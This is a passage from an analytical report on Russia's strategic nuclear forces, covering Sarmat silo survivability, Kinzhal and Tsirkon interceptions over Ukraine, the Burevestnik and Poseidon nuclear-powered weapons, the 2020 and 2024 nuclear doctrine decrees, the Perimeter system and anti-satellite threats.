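Sarmat must be based in a silo because it weighs 200 tonnes, too much for a road vehicle to carry in the field. Silo basing allows the missile to be large enough to carry ten warheads and heavy decoys, and perhaps to fly a long route, all of which help it against missile defences. But the silo is also a fixed target that satellites have photographed many times.

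Suppose Russia has deployed all 46 Sarmats with ten warheads each, and the United States aims two warheads at every silo. With the same 74% kill probability, about three missiles would survive. If four-fifths of their warheads work, 25 would reach the US defence. On average, about eight would get through if the United States spread its 44 interceptors as evenly as possible, and about 12 if it fired three at each warhead until it ran out. A heavy missile is therefore useful for retaliation, because even a few survivors can overwhelm the present defence. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium lists this as one of Sarmat's purposes.

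But if the United States sends a third warhead at each silo, fewer than one silo survives on average, and it has used 138 warheads to destroy 460. Few targets offer such a favourable exchange, which is why large missiles with multiple warheads attract a first strike. The estimate assumes that the silos are no harder than Press supposes, that misses are independent of one another and that US intelligence is correct. Russia is also adding air defences around its silos, but neither these defences nor the uncertainty in the assumptions changes the incentive much.

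Russia could avoid the problem by launching on warning. Kristensen and colleagues write that Russian silo missiles stand ready to fire within minutes, and the repaired radars Putin mentioned in his 2018 speech are meant to provide the warning. If all 46 Sarmats left in time and 80% of them worked, 368 warheads would reach the US defences. The 44 interceptors could stop about 22 of them if each engaged a different warhead, and decoys would lower that number. In this case the special features hardly matter, because the same number of any other missile with ten warheads would also overwhelm the defence.

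So Sarmat's advantages over the Voevoda matter only in the narrow range of cases where a few heavy missiles survive and the defence is much stronger than today's. Its main contribution is to replace Russia's existing heavy missiles, which will soon be too old to keep in service. The missile expert Etienne Marcuz told The Insider that deploying Sarmat would not in itself change the strategic balance. Heavy missiles are also good at destroying hardened targets, including US missile silos, and that ability is most useful to the side that fires first.

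Sarmat may eventually improve Avangard's prospects, though the gliders would still be based in silos. Kristensen and colleagues think a few Sarmats could carry gliders when the SS-19s wear out. If one Sarmat carried three gliders instead of ten warheads, the swap would be worthwhile once the defence could stop seven in ten ordinary warheads, compared with five in six for the SS-19.

### Fast missiles over Ukraine

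The war in Ukraine has tested Putin's 2018 claims about the Kinzhal missile. He said that it flies at ten times the speed of sound, manoeuvres throughout its flight and can overcome all existing air and missile defences. Kinzhal is a ballistic missile, closely related to the ground-launched Iskander, that a fighter aircraft carries to high altitude and releases. In 2019 Putin made similar claims for Tsirkon, a cruise missile for ships and submarines with a stated speed of nine times the speed of sound. Both missiles can carry nuclear or conventional warheads.

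Air defences can stop some very fast missiles. Ukraine received its first US-made Patriot batteries in April 2023, and on 4 May one of them shot down a Kinzhal missile near Kyiv. The Pentagon confirmed the interception within days. Ukraine reported shooting down six more Kinzhals in one night on 16 May. Russia denied having fired that many and said it had destroyed a Patriot battery, while US officials acknowledged some damage to one. In March 2024 Ukraine also reported shooting down two Tsirkon missiles over Kyiv.

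Kinzhals and Tsirkons are nevertheless hard to stop. In August 2024 Ukraine's commander-in-chief reported that Ukraine had intercepted 28 of 111 Kinzhals and two of six Tsirkons so far in the war. These figures come from one of the combatants, and they don't measure Patriot's success per shot, because many of the missiles were aimed at places that no Patriot protected. Interception rates also change as each side adapts. Russia reportedly altered the final dive of its Iskanders and Kinzhals in 2025, and Ukrainian air force data show the share of ballistic missiles intercepted falling from 37% that August to 6% in September. Even the earlier rate of about one Kinzhal in four would be far too low against a nuclear attack, because it gives a defence less than a 1% chance of stopping four missiles out of four.

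We can infer little about Avangard from these results. Patriot hit its targets in the last seconds of flight, after the air had slowed them, and each battery protected an area a few tens of kilometres across. Russia built Avangard to avoid midcourse interceptors, which played no part in Ukraine. Avangard also starts at more than twice Kinzhal's claimed top speed. If a radar detects its target 100 km away, the crew has 50 seconds to deal with a missile flying at 2 km per second, and 25 seconds at 4 km per second. No Patriot batteries protect American cities. The record in Ukraine makes it plausible that a good short-range defence could sometimes hit a glider in its final dive, but nobody has tested whether any existing interceptor could do so at Avangard's speed.

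During the war, Russia has also introduced Oreshnik, an intermediate-range ballistic missile that Putin did not mention in 2018. Russia first fired it in November 2024, at the factory in Dnipro that once built the Voevoda. Arms Control Wonk's *Putin’s wonder weapons* describes this as apparently the first combat use of a missile of that class, although it flew a shorter distance than the class implies. Oreshnik can carry nuclear or conventional warheads. According to Janes, Russia's defence ministry says that an Oreshnik unit in Belarus has gone on combat duty. From there the missile could reach any capital in the European Union but not the US mainland, so it increases the threat to NATO's European members without adding to Russia's ability to retaliate against American cities.

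## Russia's nuclear-powered weapons, Burevestnik and Poseidon

Two other weapons from Putin's 2018 speech could reach American cities without passing near a midcourse interceptor. Burevestnik is a cruise missile, which flies on wings like a small pilotless aircraft, and Poseidon is a very large torpedo. Each would carry a nuclear warhead, and each runs on a nuclear reactor, which in principle gives it unlimited range. Russia has tested both but, as far as outsiders can tell, has not deployed either.

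### A reactor in place of a flame

A jet engine compresses air, heats it by burning fuel, and expels it from the back through a turbine that drives the compressor. A reactor can supply the heat instead. In a direct-cycle engine, the air passes through narrow channels in the hot reactor core. In an indirect-cycle engine, a liquid metal or a gas carries heat from the core to the air, which stays outside the core. The indirect design is cleaner but heavier.

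Russia has published no specifications for Burevestnik. Hecla and Kemp (2026), in *Modeling the Performance of the Burevestnik Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile*, reconstructed its design from defence ministry videos, using a workbench, a fire extinguisher and a pallet truck in the factory footage for scale. They estimate that the missile is 9.5 m long, weighs about 3.3 tonnes and flies at about 0.79 times the speed of sound. It would need about 4.3 megawatts of heat to cruise, which a direct-cycle engine with a core 50 cm across, fuelled with highly enriched uranium, could provide. They all but rule out a ramjet, a simpler engine without a compressor or turbine, because at this speed it would need more than 50 megawatts from the same space. These findings all assume that the videos show the real missile.

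Producing 4.3 megawatts would take about 360 kg of jet fuel an hour, or 5.4 tonnes for a 15-hour flight, which is far more than the whole missile weighs. The reactor would split about three grams of uranium in the same time. Hecla and Kemp expect heat and radiation to ruin the engine, the electronics or the lubricants long before the uranium runs out, and they estimate that the missile could fly for tens to hundreds of hours. In a hundred hours, it could fly more than twice round the Earth.

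Between 1957 and 1964, the United States worked on a similar weapon, Project Pluto, a supersonic cruise missile with a nuclear ramjet. The project reached successful ground tests of the engine. CSIS attributes its cancellation to safety and environmental problems, while Hecla and Kemp say Congress saw no clear military purpose in it. Both objections also apply to Burevestnik.

### Flying low and arriving late

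An ordinary cruise missile loses much of its range if it flies low all the way, because air is thickest near the ground. Burevestnik could stay low for its entire flight and take long detours around radars. CSIS estimates that a ground radar can detect a missile flying that low from about 40 km away, a distance the missile would cover in about two and a half minutes at 930 km per hour.

Detours would make Burevestnik's long flight even longer. The shortest route from its suspected launch site to Washington is about 7,600 km, which would take a little over eight hours, compared with half an hour for an ICBM. Going the opposite way round the world would take about 35 hours. The videos show that it launches with rocket boosters, which Hecla and Kemp think infrared satellites could detect. The United States might well know for most of a day that a missile was on its way without knowing where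 it was.

Once a defender has found Burevestnik, fighters can catch it and short-range air-defence missiles can hit it. A radar aircraft at 9 km can detect a low-flying missile roughly 400 km away, which gives 25 minutes of warning instead of two and a half. Hecla and Kemp found no design features that would make Burevestnik harder to detect than other cruise missiles, and its size may make it easier. Defenders in Ukraine, Israel and the Red Sea have shot down cruise missiles in large numbers. The main difficulty for the United States would be watching every approach to a continent at once, which hours of warning would make easier.

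In a nuclear war, Russian ballistic missiles would arrive first and might destroy the radars and the airfields that the radar aircraft need. A Burevestnik arriving eight hours later could then fly in almost unopposed, but Russia would hardly need it, because the ballistic missiles would already have got through.

The engine also leaves a radioactive trail, because neutrons escaping from the reactor make the surrounding air radioactive. Hecla and Kemp estimate that this produces at least 5 terabecquerels per megawatt-hour, or more than 300 terabecquerels over a 15-hour flight. Nearly all of it is argon-41, half of which decays in under two hours. Monitoring stations may be able to detect these traces, which would help outsiders confirm a test, but the detection would come too late to guide a fighter to the missile.

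### Failed tests, a fatal accident and one long flight

Burevestnik's early test record is worse than Sarmat's. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit, counts at least 13 tests since 2016, two of them partial successes, according to *What happened to Putin's six nuclear super weapons?* (Cole, 2026).

The worst accident happened on 8 August 2019 at Nyonoksa, a naval test site on the White Sea. An explosion killed members of a team recovering a missile that Russia had lost at sea. Kristensen and colleagues count five scientists and two soldiers among the dead. Cole gives five deaths, and Hecla and Kemp write of at least five scientists from Rosatom, the state nuclear corporation. The sources may differ only over whether to include the soldiers.

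Russian officials did not explain what had exploded, but the evidence points to a reactor. Russia's weather service reported short-lived products of nuclear fission in the air at nearby Severodvinsk and later deleted the statement. Doctors told reporters that the injured were contaminated with caesium-137, which also comes from fission. In the following week, Russian stations in the international network that monitors for nuclear tests stopped sending data along the plume's expected path. Hecla and Kemp conclude that the missile carried a reactor and that a chain reaction started in it during the recovery.

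Testing moved back to Novaya Zemlya, an Arctic archipelago. *Russia Resumes Burevestnik Testing* (Lewis, 2021) identified launch preparations there in radar satellite images from August 2021. In October 2023 Putin announced a successful test but gave no details. *Russia tested nuclear-powered missile with global range, Putin says* (Associated Press, 2023) noted that many Western experts were sceptical about the weapon.

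The evidence for the flight of 21 October 2025 is much stronger. Putin said the missile had flown for about 15 hours and covered 14,000 km. Norway confirmed a launch from Novaya Zemlya, and its officials said the missile had flown significantly longer than before but gave no figures. Flight-tracking data show that US aircraft built to collect radioactive particles had moved to the region.

Putin's figures are at least consistent with each other and with earlier footage, since they imply an average speed of 930 km per hour, close to what Hecla and Kemp calculated from that footage. If the missile really stayed up for 15 hours, the reactor must have powered most of the flight, because the missile could not have carried enough ordinary fuel. The IISS, which Cole cites, describes the flight as apparently the first successful long-endurance test. The missile probably flew circuits near the test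 range, in which case the test demonstrated the engine but not the ability to navigate past defences to a distant target.

Russia appeared ready to fly Burevestnik again in the summer of 2026. Nilsen (2026), in *Russia readies for Burevestnik test season*, reported aircraft and ships in place around Novaya Zemlya in late August. The Insider's *Russia is preparing another test of its “flying Chornobyl” Burevestnik cruise missile* (2026) added that both of Russia's Il-976 aircraft, which track missiles and record their flight data, had arrived at the local airfield. A month later commentators were still waiting for the launch, and Cole's survey of the weapons, from 25 November, mentions no flight after October 2025, so the only public evidence that Burevestnik works is one long flight.

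### The site near Vologda

In 2024 Decker Eveleth, an analyst at the US research organisation CNA, identified a probable base for Burevestnik about 360 km north of Moscow. The site has nine launch pads in three groups, protected by earth banks, and roads connect it to the bunkers of Vologda-20, one of Russia's national stores of nuclear warheads. Construction began in 2021. By March 2026, according to Kristensen and colleagues, Russia had finished many parts of the site but only four of the nine buildings that look like launcher garages. They think work to integrate the missile is probably under way there.

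Kristensen and colleagues call the location highly unusual, because Russia does not normally put launchers beside a warhead store. Putting them there would shorten the journey from bunker to missile. But the location is now public, and an attacker could destroy the missiles, their warheads and possibly much of the store with a few weapons.

Russia could get round this by moving the launchers. Russian state media have said that modified versions of the road-mobile Iskander and Oreshnik launchers could carry Burevestnik. Hecla and Kemp suggest another option, which they label speculative: Russia could launch the missiles early in a crisis and let them circle out of reach, which would protect them from a first strike. But Russia has not shown that it can land a Burevestnik safely, so if the crisis passed, it would have to crash each missile with its reactor and nuclear warhead. American leaders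 would also have to decide whether the launches were the start of an attack.

### Poseidon and its submarines

Poseidon is an uncrewed, reactor-powered underwater vehicle that is launched from a submarine and can cross an ocean. The first submarine adapted for it, Belgorod, joined the navy in July 2022. A second, Khabarovsk, was due to be ready in 2021 but was launched only in November 2025. Each can reportedly carry six Poseidons. Russia plans to base both submarines in Kamchatka, on the Pacific coast, and to build at least one more.

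Underwater trials of Poseidon began in December 2018. Kristensen and colleagues list an apparently aborted test in November 2022, the ejection of a dummy from Belgorod in January 2023 and a possible further test that June. Russian sources said in early 2023 that the first batch was complete and would soon go to Belgorod. The most important test took place in the Kara Sea, east of Novaya Zemlya, in late October 2025, about a week after Burevestnik's long flight. Putin said that Poseidon had left its submarine, started its reactor and run on nuclear power for a time. Nobody outside Russia has published evidence of how far or how fast the weapon went.

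### Yield and the tsunami claim

Poseidon became known in November 2015, when Russian television showed a briefing slide over a general's shoulder, perhaps deliberately. The slide described a weapon that would make coastal areas unusable by contaminating them with radiation. Early press reports said its warhead had a yield of 100 megatons. In 2018 a Russian defence-industry source told TASS the figure was two megatons. Kristensen and colleagues say only that the weapon is rumoured to have a large yield, possibly of several megatons.

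A yield of two megatons is more plausible for Poseidon than 100 megatons. The largest bomb ever built, which the Soviet Union designed for 100 megatons and tested at about half that in 1961, weighed about 27 tonnes and was too wide to fit inside Poseidon's hull, by most estimates of the hull's size. Fifty times the yield would also give less than four times the radius of destruction. A two-megaton explosion at the surface would wreck ordinary houses out to about 6 km, and a 100-megaton explosion would do so out to about 21 km.

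In May 2022 the state television presenter Dmitry Kiselyov told viewers that a single Poseidon could raise a wave 500 m high and drown Britain, but this is physically implausible. An earthquake makes a tsunami by suddenly shifting hundreds of kilometres of seabed. The very long waves this produces lose little energy as they cross an ocean. A bomb pushes water out of a hole a few kilometres wide at most. Only a few per cent of its energy goes into waves, and these are short, spread out in a ring and tend to break on the shallow continental shelf before they reach the coast.

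In 1946 the United States measured the waves from a 23-kiloton bomb that it exploded underwater in Bikini lagoon. They were 29 m high at a distance of 300 m but less than 3 m high at 3.7 km. A larger bomb in deeper water would make larger waves, but even if 5% of the energy of a two-megaton explosion went into them, they would carry only about a tenth of a megaton. Estimates of the energy of the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami range from roughly one to five megatons.

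Contamination is the more serious threat. The Bikini explosion drenched the target ships in radioactive spray, and the US Navy gave up trying to clean most of them. A Poseidon that exploded inside a harbour could destroy the port and much of the surrounding city, and leave the ruins dangerous to enter. The damage would be on about the same scale as that from a large missile warhead aimed at the same place.

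### What could stop a torpedo

Missile defences cannot stop Poseidon because it stays underwater. A defender would need the tools of anti-submarine warfare: seabed microphones, sonar buoys dropped by aircraft, mines and torpedoes. According to Russian accounts, Poseidon can reach a depth of about 1,000 m and speeds of between 100 and 200 km per hour. At 200 km per hour, it would outrun any torpedo in Western service. Even at 100 km per hour, a torpedo would have to be waiting ahead of it, because one that started from behind would probably never catch up.

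But travelling fast makes Poseidon noisier and easier for seabed microphones to detect. At 100 km per hour it would take 60 hours to cover the roughly 6,000 km from Kamchatka to San Francisco, and would be audible for much of the way. At a quieter 20 km per hour it would take more than twelve days. It also has to finish near a coast or in a port, where a defender can concentrate sensors and mines. Whether the US Navy could stop it with present equipment is unknown. Sinking the submarine that carries it before launch looks easier. There are only two such submarines, both based at one port, so the US Navy could devote a great deal of attention to each.

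Poseidon would take days to reach the United States, but the delay does little to weaken it as a deterrent, because an attacker gains little from losing its cities a few days later. Its slowness even has a benefit, because it cannot destroy US missiles before they leave their silos. Russia could try to place Poseidons off the American coast in advance, but their targets would still be ports, and the United States would keep the forces it needs to retaliate.

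The delay weakens the threat in other ways. Sixty hours is long enough to move many people out of a port city, if the government has detected the launch and the roads still work. The war might also end before the torpedo arrives. If the two sides agreed a ceasefire on the second day, Russia would need to recall the torpedo from a kilometre down in the Pacific, where ordinary radio does not reach. That would require a communication link, which an enemy might try to imitate or block. Without a recall, the torpedo would break the ceasefire. Burevestnik poses a milder version of the same problem.

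### Putin's claim that both are ready

On 4 November 2025 Putin gave awards to the designers of both weapons and, as Cole reports, announced that they were ready for deployment. But little more than a week earlier, after the Burevestnik flight, he had said that "substantial work" remained before the missile could go on combat duty. He had also told his commanders to decide what class of weapon it was, work out how they might use it and start preparing bases.

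The independent evidence fits the earlier statement. Four months after the awards, the Vologda site was unfinished, and Kristensen and colleagues did not believe that Poseidon was operational. Khabarovsk had been launched only in November, and a new submarine normally needs long trials. Cole found in late November 2026 that there was still little verified information about the status of either weapon. Satellite images cannot show what is inside a submarine, so Belgorod might already have a few Poseidons on board, but no public evidence shows that it does.

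### Insurance against a defence that does not exist

Igor Korotchenko, editor of the Russian magazine *National Defence*, set out Russia's case for Burevestnik clearly in August 2026 (Мулько, 2026, *Эксперт отметил роль ракеты "Буревестник" в обеспечении стратегического баланса*). He said Golden Dome is meant above all to intercept missiles from low orbit, so Russia is testing a missile that flies low and is hard to detect. This may be a reason to continue the project, but it cannot be why Russia began it, since the first tests came nine years before the United States announced Golden Dome.

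Some Western analysts agree that the weapons help. Warren (2025), in *What New Russian Nuclear Weapons Mean*, argues that Russia's new systems, including these two, strengthen its second strike because they penetrate defences better and the mobile ones are harder to destroy, though he does not consider them revolutionary. Ajay Kothari goes much further in a Washington Examiner opinion piece, published in Russian translation as ИноСМИ's *В США признали* (2026). He accuses US research institutes of refusing to face the problem, thinks Burevestnik could probably get through Golden Dome, and wants the United States to build its own. He also writes that it could circle the Earth 100 times. That would take about six months at its estimated speed, but Hecla and Kemp, whose model he cites, estimate that it can fly for hundreds of hours at most.

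CSIS disagrees, arguing that Russia's existing missiles can already get through US defences and that the new weapon does not change the balance. The numbers support this for now. Suppose a US first strike destroyed 90% of Russia's roughly 1,796 deployed strategic warheads and 80% of the remainder worked. About 144 would reach the US defences, and the present 44 interceptors, if they hit half the time, could stop perhaps 22. To keep the number getting through below ten, Glaser and Fetter's lower threshold, the defence would have to stop 93% of them. Even if no decoys worked, that would require firing four interceptors at each warhead, or about 576 in all, thirteen times as many as the United States has.

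If the United States ever built a defence that good, Poseidon would start to matter. Twelve torpedoes at sea, with 80% of them working, could destroy nine or ten coastal cities, which alone roughly meets the same threshold. Ballistic warheads all pass through space, so one breakthrough in telling them from decoys could make most of Russia's arsenal less effective at once, but it would not affect a weapon that travels under water. This is the best argument for Poseidon, but it depends on both submarines being at sea and undetected, and navies usually have some of their boats in port.

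The case for Burevestnik is weaker, because Russia already has cruise missiles that fly low and approach from unexpected directions. Its bombers carry them, and most of the fleet remains, although Ukrainian drones destroyed seven of those bombers in June 2025. Russia has also shown a new air-launched missile, the Kh-BD, with a stated range of more than 6,500 km on ordinary fuel. Kristensen and colleagues report that Militarnyi obtained procurement documents for 32 of them, some apparently with nuclear warheads. A bomber over the Arctic could reach much of the United States with such a missile. Burevestnik can take longer detours and does not need an airfield, but while its launchers are at Vologda it is easier to destroy than a bomber that has taken off.

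Hecla and Kemp suggest a second, psychological motive. They call Burevestnik a "prestige weapon" that can frighten an adversary without being decisive or even practical. CSIS likewise thinks Putin used the 2025 test to discourage the United States from sending Tomahawk cruise missiles to Ukraine and to improve his position on arms control. A weapon can serve this purpose before anyone deploys it, which may help explain why Russia's announcements have come so far ahead of deployment.

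Russia's fear of future defences could still be sincere. Russian media date the start of Burevestnik's development to 2001, so Russia has worked on it for about 25 years and has made only one long flight. With such a slow project, a government that expected a strong US defence in the 2040s would have to start well before it could know whether the defence would work. That justifies the research better than it justifies a large force, since the United States would need years to build hundreds of interceptors and Russia would see them being built.

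## Russian rules for nuclear use and threats to satellites

Burevestnik and Poseidon would matter only against a defence that the United States has not built. Russia faces a more immediate danger that a first strike could destroy its missiles or cut them off from their commanders. It has cheaper ways to deal with that danger, such as launching early, keeping a back-up route for the launch order, and attacking the satellites that US forces use to find targets and track missiles.

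### The 2020 and 2024 decrees

Putin signed a decree on nuclear deterrence on 2 June 2020 and replaced it on 19 November 2024. Bugos (2020), in *Russia Releases Nuclear Deterrence Policy*, notes that Russia had never published its policy in a single document before the 2020 decree. Little in that decree was new, however, and Sokov (2020), in *Russia Clarifies Its Nuclear Deterrence Policy*, describes it as mostly settling points that earlier military doctrines had left vague. The table compares the conditions for nuclear use in the two decrees, using CNA's translation of the first, *Foundations of State Policy of the Russian Federation in the Area of Nuclear Deterrence* (2020), and the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024) for the second.

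| Condition | 2020 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Warning of a ballistic missile launch | Reliable information that missiles are attacking Russia or its allies | Unchanged |
| Use of nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction | Against the territory of Russia or its allies | Also against Russian forces and facilities abroad |
| Attack on critical state or military sites | If losing them could disrupt a nuclear response | Essentially unchanged |
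| Conventional aggression | If it puts "the very existence of the state" in jeopardy | If it critically threatens the sovereignty or territory of Russia or Belarus |
| Warning of a mass aerospace attack | Absent | Reliable data that many aircraft, missiles or drones have taken off and crossed the border |

Meeting a condition makes nuclear use possible but does not oblige the president to order it.

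Russia can use the launch-warning condition to justify launch on warning. Neither the 2020 nor the 2024 decree requires the incoming missiles to be nuclear, presumably because a radar cannot tell what a warhead contains. The condition on critical sites plausibly covers radars, command posts and communications, and also applies whatever weapons the attacker uses. Both conditions were already in the 2020 decree. Kristensen and colleagues summarise the 2020 decree using only its two general grounds for nuclear use, an attack with weapons of mass destruction and a threat to the state's existence, which makes the 2024 list look like a bigger change than it was.

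The condition on mass aerospace attack extends the same idea to weapons that do not follow a ballistic path. A conventional attack on Russia's silos and command posts would rely heavily on such weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons* (2026), Russian officials worry that advances in US long-range conventional weapons and missile defences threaten the survival of their nuclear forces. But the condition applies only once the attack crosses Russia's border, which may leave little time to respond. A cruise missile flying at 900 km per hour needs half an hour to reach a target 450 km inside Russia, while a hypersonic missile averaging 2 km per second needs less than four minutes. The decree does not specify how many aircraft or drones count as a "massive" launch.

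Both decrees list missile defences only among the dangers that nuclear deterrence is supposed to neutralise. Neither makes deploying interceptors, on the ground or in space, a reason to use nuclear weapons. The 2024 decree adds anti-satellite weapons to the dangers. It also drops two restraints found in the 2020 decree, by requiring nuclear forces to be kept at a "sufficient" rather than "minimally sufficient" level and by no longer listing compliance with arms control obligations as a principle of deterrence.

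### What the war in Ukraine explains

Most of the 2024 changes concern Ukraine. Under the new decree, Russia treats aggression by a non-nuclear state with a nuclear state's support as a joint attack, which is plainly how it sees Ukraine and the countries that arm it. The lower threshold for nuclear use in response to conventional aggression and the mention of Belarus, where Russia says it has stationed nuclear weapons, are also tied to the war. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Revises Nuclear Use Doctrine* links the revision to Russian warnings over US policy in the war. Washington had just allowed Ukraine to fire long-range US missiles into Russia.

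Ukraine fired ATACMS short-range ballistic missiles at an arms depot in the Bryansk region on the day Putin signed the decree. That attack met the launch-warning condition, read literally. Russia replied two days later with the conventional Oreshnik strike on Dnipro. Ukraine has since sent hundreds of drones across the border in a single night, again without a nuclear response. Kristensen and colleagues conclude that Russia's nuclear signalling is mainly meant to keep the United States and NATO from intervening directly. They and the Congressional Research Service say it is unclear whether the Russian military has changed its actual plans.

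The provisions that protect a second strike are older than the full-scale invasion of Ukraine and have a different purpose. In October 2018 Putin said Russia would use nuclear weapons only once it was certain that an attack on its territory was under way. The clause on mass aerospace attack probably serves both purposes, since it covers Ukrainian drones as well as a US conventional strike on Russia's nuclear forces.

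### Ready to fire within minutes

Russia's silo and submarine missiles have their warheads fitted and can launch within minutes. Liquid-fuelled missiles such as the Voevoda are kept in their silos with full, sealed tanks, and solid-fuelled ones need no fuelling. Crews keep the guidance systems powered and target data ready. Submarines can also fire from the pier, so those in port can take part in a launch on warning, although they would be easy targets if Russia waited.

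In an attack, infrared satellites should detect the exhaust of the rising missiles within a minute or two. Ground radars confirm the attack when the warheads come over the horizon, roughly 10 to 15 minutes before an ICBM warhead lands. Kristensen and colleagues write that Putin, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff are thought to be the only people with briefcases for authorising nuclear use. An order from Putin needs the signature of one of the other two. The General Staff can send a preliminary command that prepares the communication links while the leaders are deciding, and the launch order follows if they approve it.

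If Russia's leaders wait for radar to confirm an ICBM attack, they might have five or ten minutes to decide. A submarine missile fired from nearby might leave them almost no time, and could also kill them.

### Perimeter and its transmitter missiles

The Soviet Union built Perimeter, known in the West as "Dead Hand", so that its missiles could still be launched if its leaders died before giving the order. Its central component is a missile that carries a radio transmitter instead of a warhead. The missile flies over the country and broadcasts launch orders to the surviving missiles, which works even if an attack has destroyed cables and radio stations. In a test in November 1984, signals from such a missile launched a heavy ICBM from the Baikonur test range. Perimeter entered service in 1985.

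Most of what outsiders know about the rest of the system comes from former Soviet officers. In their accounts, Perimeter does nothing until the leadership switches it on in a crisis. Sensors then monitor for the flashes, ground shocks and radiation of nuclear explosions, while other equipment checks whether the General Staff is still in contact. If the system detects explosions and a loss of contact, a few officers in a deep bunker receive the authority to launch the transmitter missiles. Soviet designers considered a fully automatic version but, by most accounts, rejected it.

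Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who worked on Perimeter, argued that it made a mistaken war less likely. A leader who doubted a warning could switch on the system and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow if the attack was real. This is a good argument if the leader trusts the system. But Perimeter also gives the launch decision to officers who cannot consult anyone and who know little beyond their sensor readings. The Soviet Union also kept this back-up secret, so it could not discourage an enemy from trying to kill the leadership.

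In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces, Sergei Karakayev, confirmed that Perimeter was still on duty. The system's newer transmitter missile, Sirena-M, uses a road-mobile launcher and is reportedly derived from the Yars ICBM. Analysts believe it is replacing an older version at Yurya, in the Kirov region. Without mobile launchers, an attacker could disable Perimeter with a few accurate warheads. Russia has not disclosed how many transmitter missiles it has or whether the system is ever switched on in peacetime.

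### The attack on the bomber bases

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service attacked several Russian air bases with 117 small drones. Agents had smuggled the drones into Russia in trucks, which drivers parked near the bases. The drones flew out through the roofs of the trucks. One of the bases, Belaya in Siberia, is more than 4,000 km from Ukraine. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft. Later satellite images showed that considerably fewer had been destroyed, among them the seven long-range bombers mentioned earlier. Russia answered five days later with a large conventional attack on Kyiv and other cities.

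The raid probably did too little damage to satisfy the rule on critical military sites, which requires damage that would disrupt a nuclear response. The drones destroyed aircraft that can carry nuclear weapons, but only a small share of them. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate of 58 strategic bombers in 2025, so Ukraine destroyed about 12%. Kristensen and colleagues count about 200 warheads at bomber bases. If each bomber accounts for an equal share, the lost aircraft could have delivered about 24 warheads, or 1.3% of Russia's deployed total. No warheads were on the aircraft, because Russian bombers do not normally carry them, and the raid did not damage Russia's silos or submarines.

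The mass-attack condition did not apply either, because the drones took off inside Russia and never crossed the border in flight. No radar or satellite could have detected this attack in time for Russia to react, which exposes a weakness in any policy that depends on warning.

An earlier Ukrainian attack tested the rule on critical sites more directly. In May 2024, while the 2020 decree was in force, drones damaged an early-warning radar at Armavir, in southern Russia. US officials told Ukraine they were worried, but Russia did not use nuclear weapons then either. The radar faces south, away from the polar route US ICBMs would take, so losing it would have left a gap in Russia's warning system but not disabled it.

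Conventional attacks on Russia's nuclear forces therefore do not automatically lead to nuclear use. The two cases are much weaker evidence of how Russia would react if the United States attacked its silos and radars with hundreds of conventional missiles. Such an attack could destroy a large part of Russia's deterrent, and Russian leaders would have good reason to expect nuclear strikes to follow.

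### Peresvet and the satellites that look for missiles

Russia also tries to make its mobile missiles harder to find. Euromaidan Press' *Russian spacecraft stalks German satellites at 88km, close enough to intercept signals* reports Moscow's claim that its Peresvet laser can blind reconnaissance satellites. In 2022 a Russian deputy prime minister said the laser worked at altitudes of up to 1,500 km, high enough to reach most imaging satellites. It has been on duty with mobile missile units since 2019, but nobody has published evidence that it has blinded a satellite.

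A ground laser can dazzle a satellite's camera by shining more light into it than the detector can handle, and a stronger beam might damage the detector permanently. The laser needs a clear sky and a camera pointed towards it, and dazzling a satellite suggests that there is something nearby worth hiding. The laser also has no effect on radar satellites, which form images from radio waves and which Lieber and Press consider the most useful satellites for hunting mobile missiles. Stein (2026), in *Taking LEO Off the Board*, finds that Russian military analysts are alarmed by commercial radar satellites because they see through cloud and undermine camouflage. Peresvet can therefore help to hide launchers from cameras, but not from the whole US surveillance system.

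Russia can attack individual satellites in other ways. In November 2021 it destroyed one of its own defunct satellites with a ground-launched missile, which The Space Review says some observers took as a warning to NATO before the invasion of Ukraine. Ars Technica's *US Space Command* (2026) reports that the command's head says Russia is now fielding anti-satellite weapons in orbit. The general was probably referring to four satellites that have shadowed US spy satellites. A similar Soviet weapon, a satellite that manoeuvred close to its target and exploded, was in service from 1978 to 1993. Stein argues that destroying satellites one by one made sense when the United States depended on a few expensive ones. Against networks of hundreds or thousands of cheap satellites, the attacker would run out of weapons first.

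### A nuclear weapon in orbit

A nuclear explosion in space could disable many satellites at once. In July 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton bomb 400 km above the Pacific. The Earth's magnetic field trapped electrons from the explosion, and over the following months their radiation disabled about a third of the roughly two dozen satellites then in low orbit. According to Meduza's *Western intelligence services say Russia could put satellite with nuclear warhead into orbit* (2026), a similar attack today could disable a third of low-orbit satellites within hours or days and more later, while officials cited by Fortune (2025) said it could disable nearly all of them. More than 10,000 working satellites are now in low orbit, so even the lower estimate means losing thousands. The damage would depend on the bomb's yield and altitude and on how well each satellite resists radiation.

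The United States disclosed in February 2024 that Russia was developing an anti-satellite weapon, which unnamed officials described as nuclear-capable. Suspicion centred on the satellite Cosmos 2553, which Russia launched in February 2022 and said was for testing electronics under radiation. SWP, a research institute in Berlin, reports that the US government rejects this explanation because the radiation in that orbit is too weak for such tests (SWP 2025). SWP adds that analysts do not think the satellite is a live weapon, although US media reports say it carries a dummy warhead.

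In October 2026 the US Defense Intelligence Agency repeated that Russia was developing a satellite to carry a nuclear weapon. The agency warned of a "rapid and sudden loss" of thousands of satellites (quoted in David 2026, *Russia is developing a nuclear space weapon, US intelligence report finds*). On 23 November the German broadcasters WDR and NDR and the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung reported that Western intelligence services had warned early that month of a possible launch within 60 days. The satellite, "Sputnik-S", had reportedly been in storage near Moscow for several years. Germany's Space Command thought it could reach orbit as early as December.

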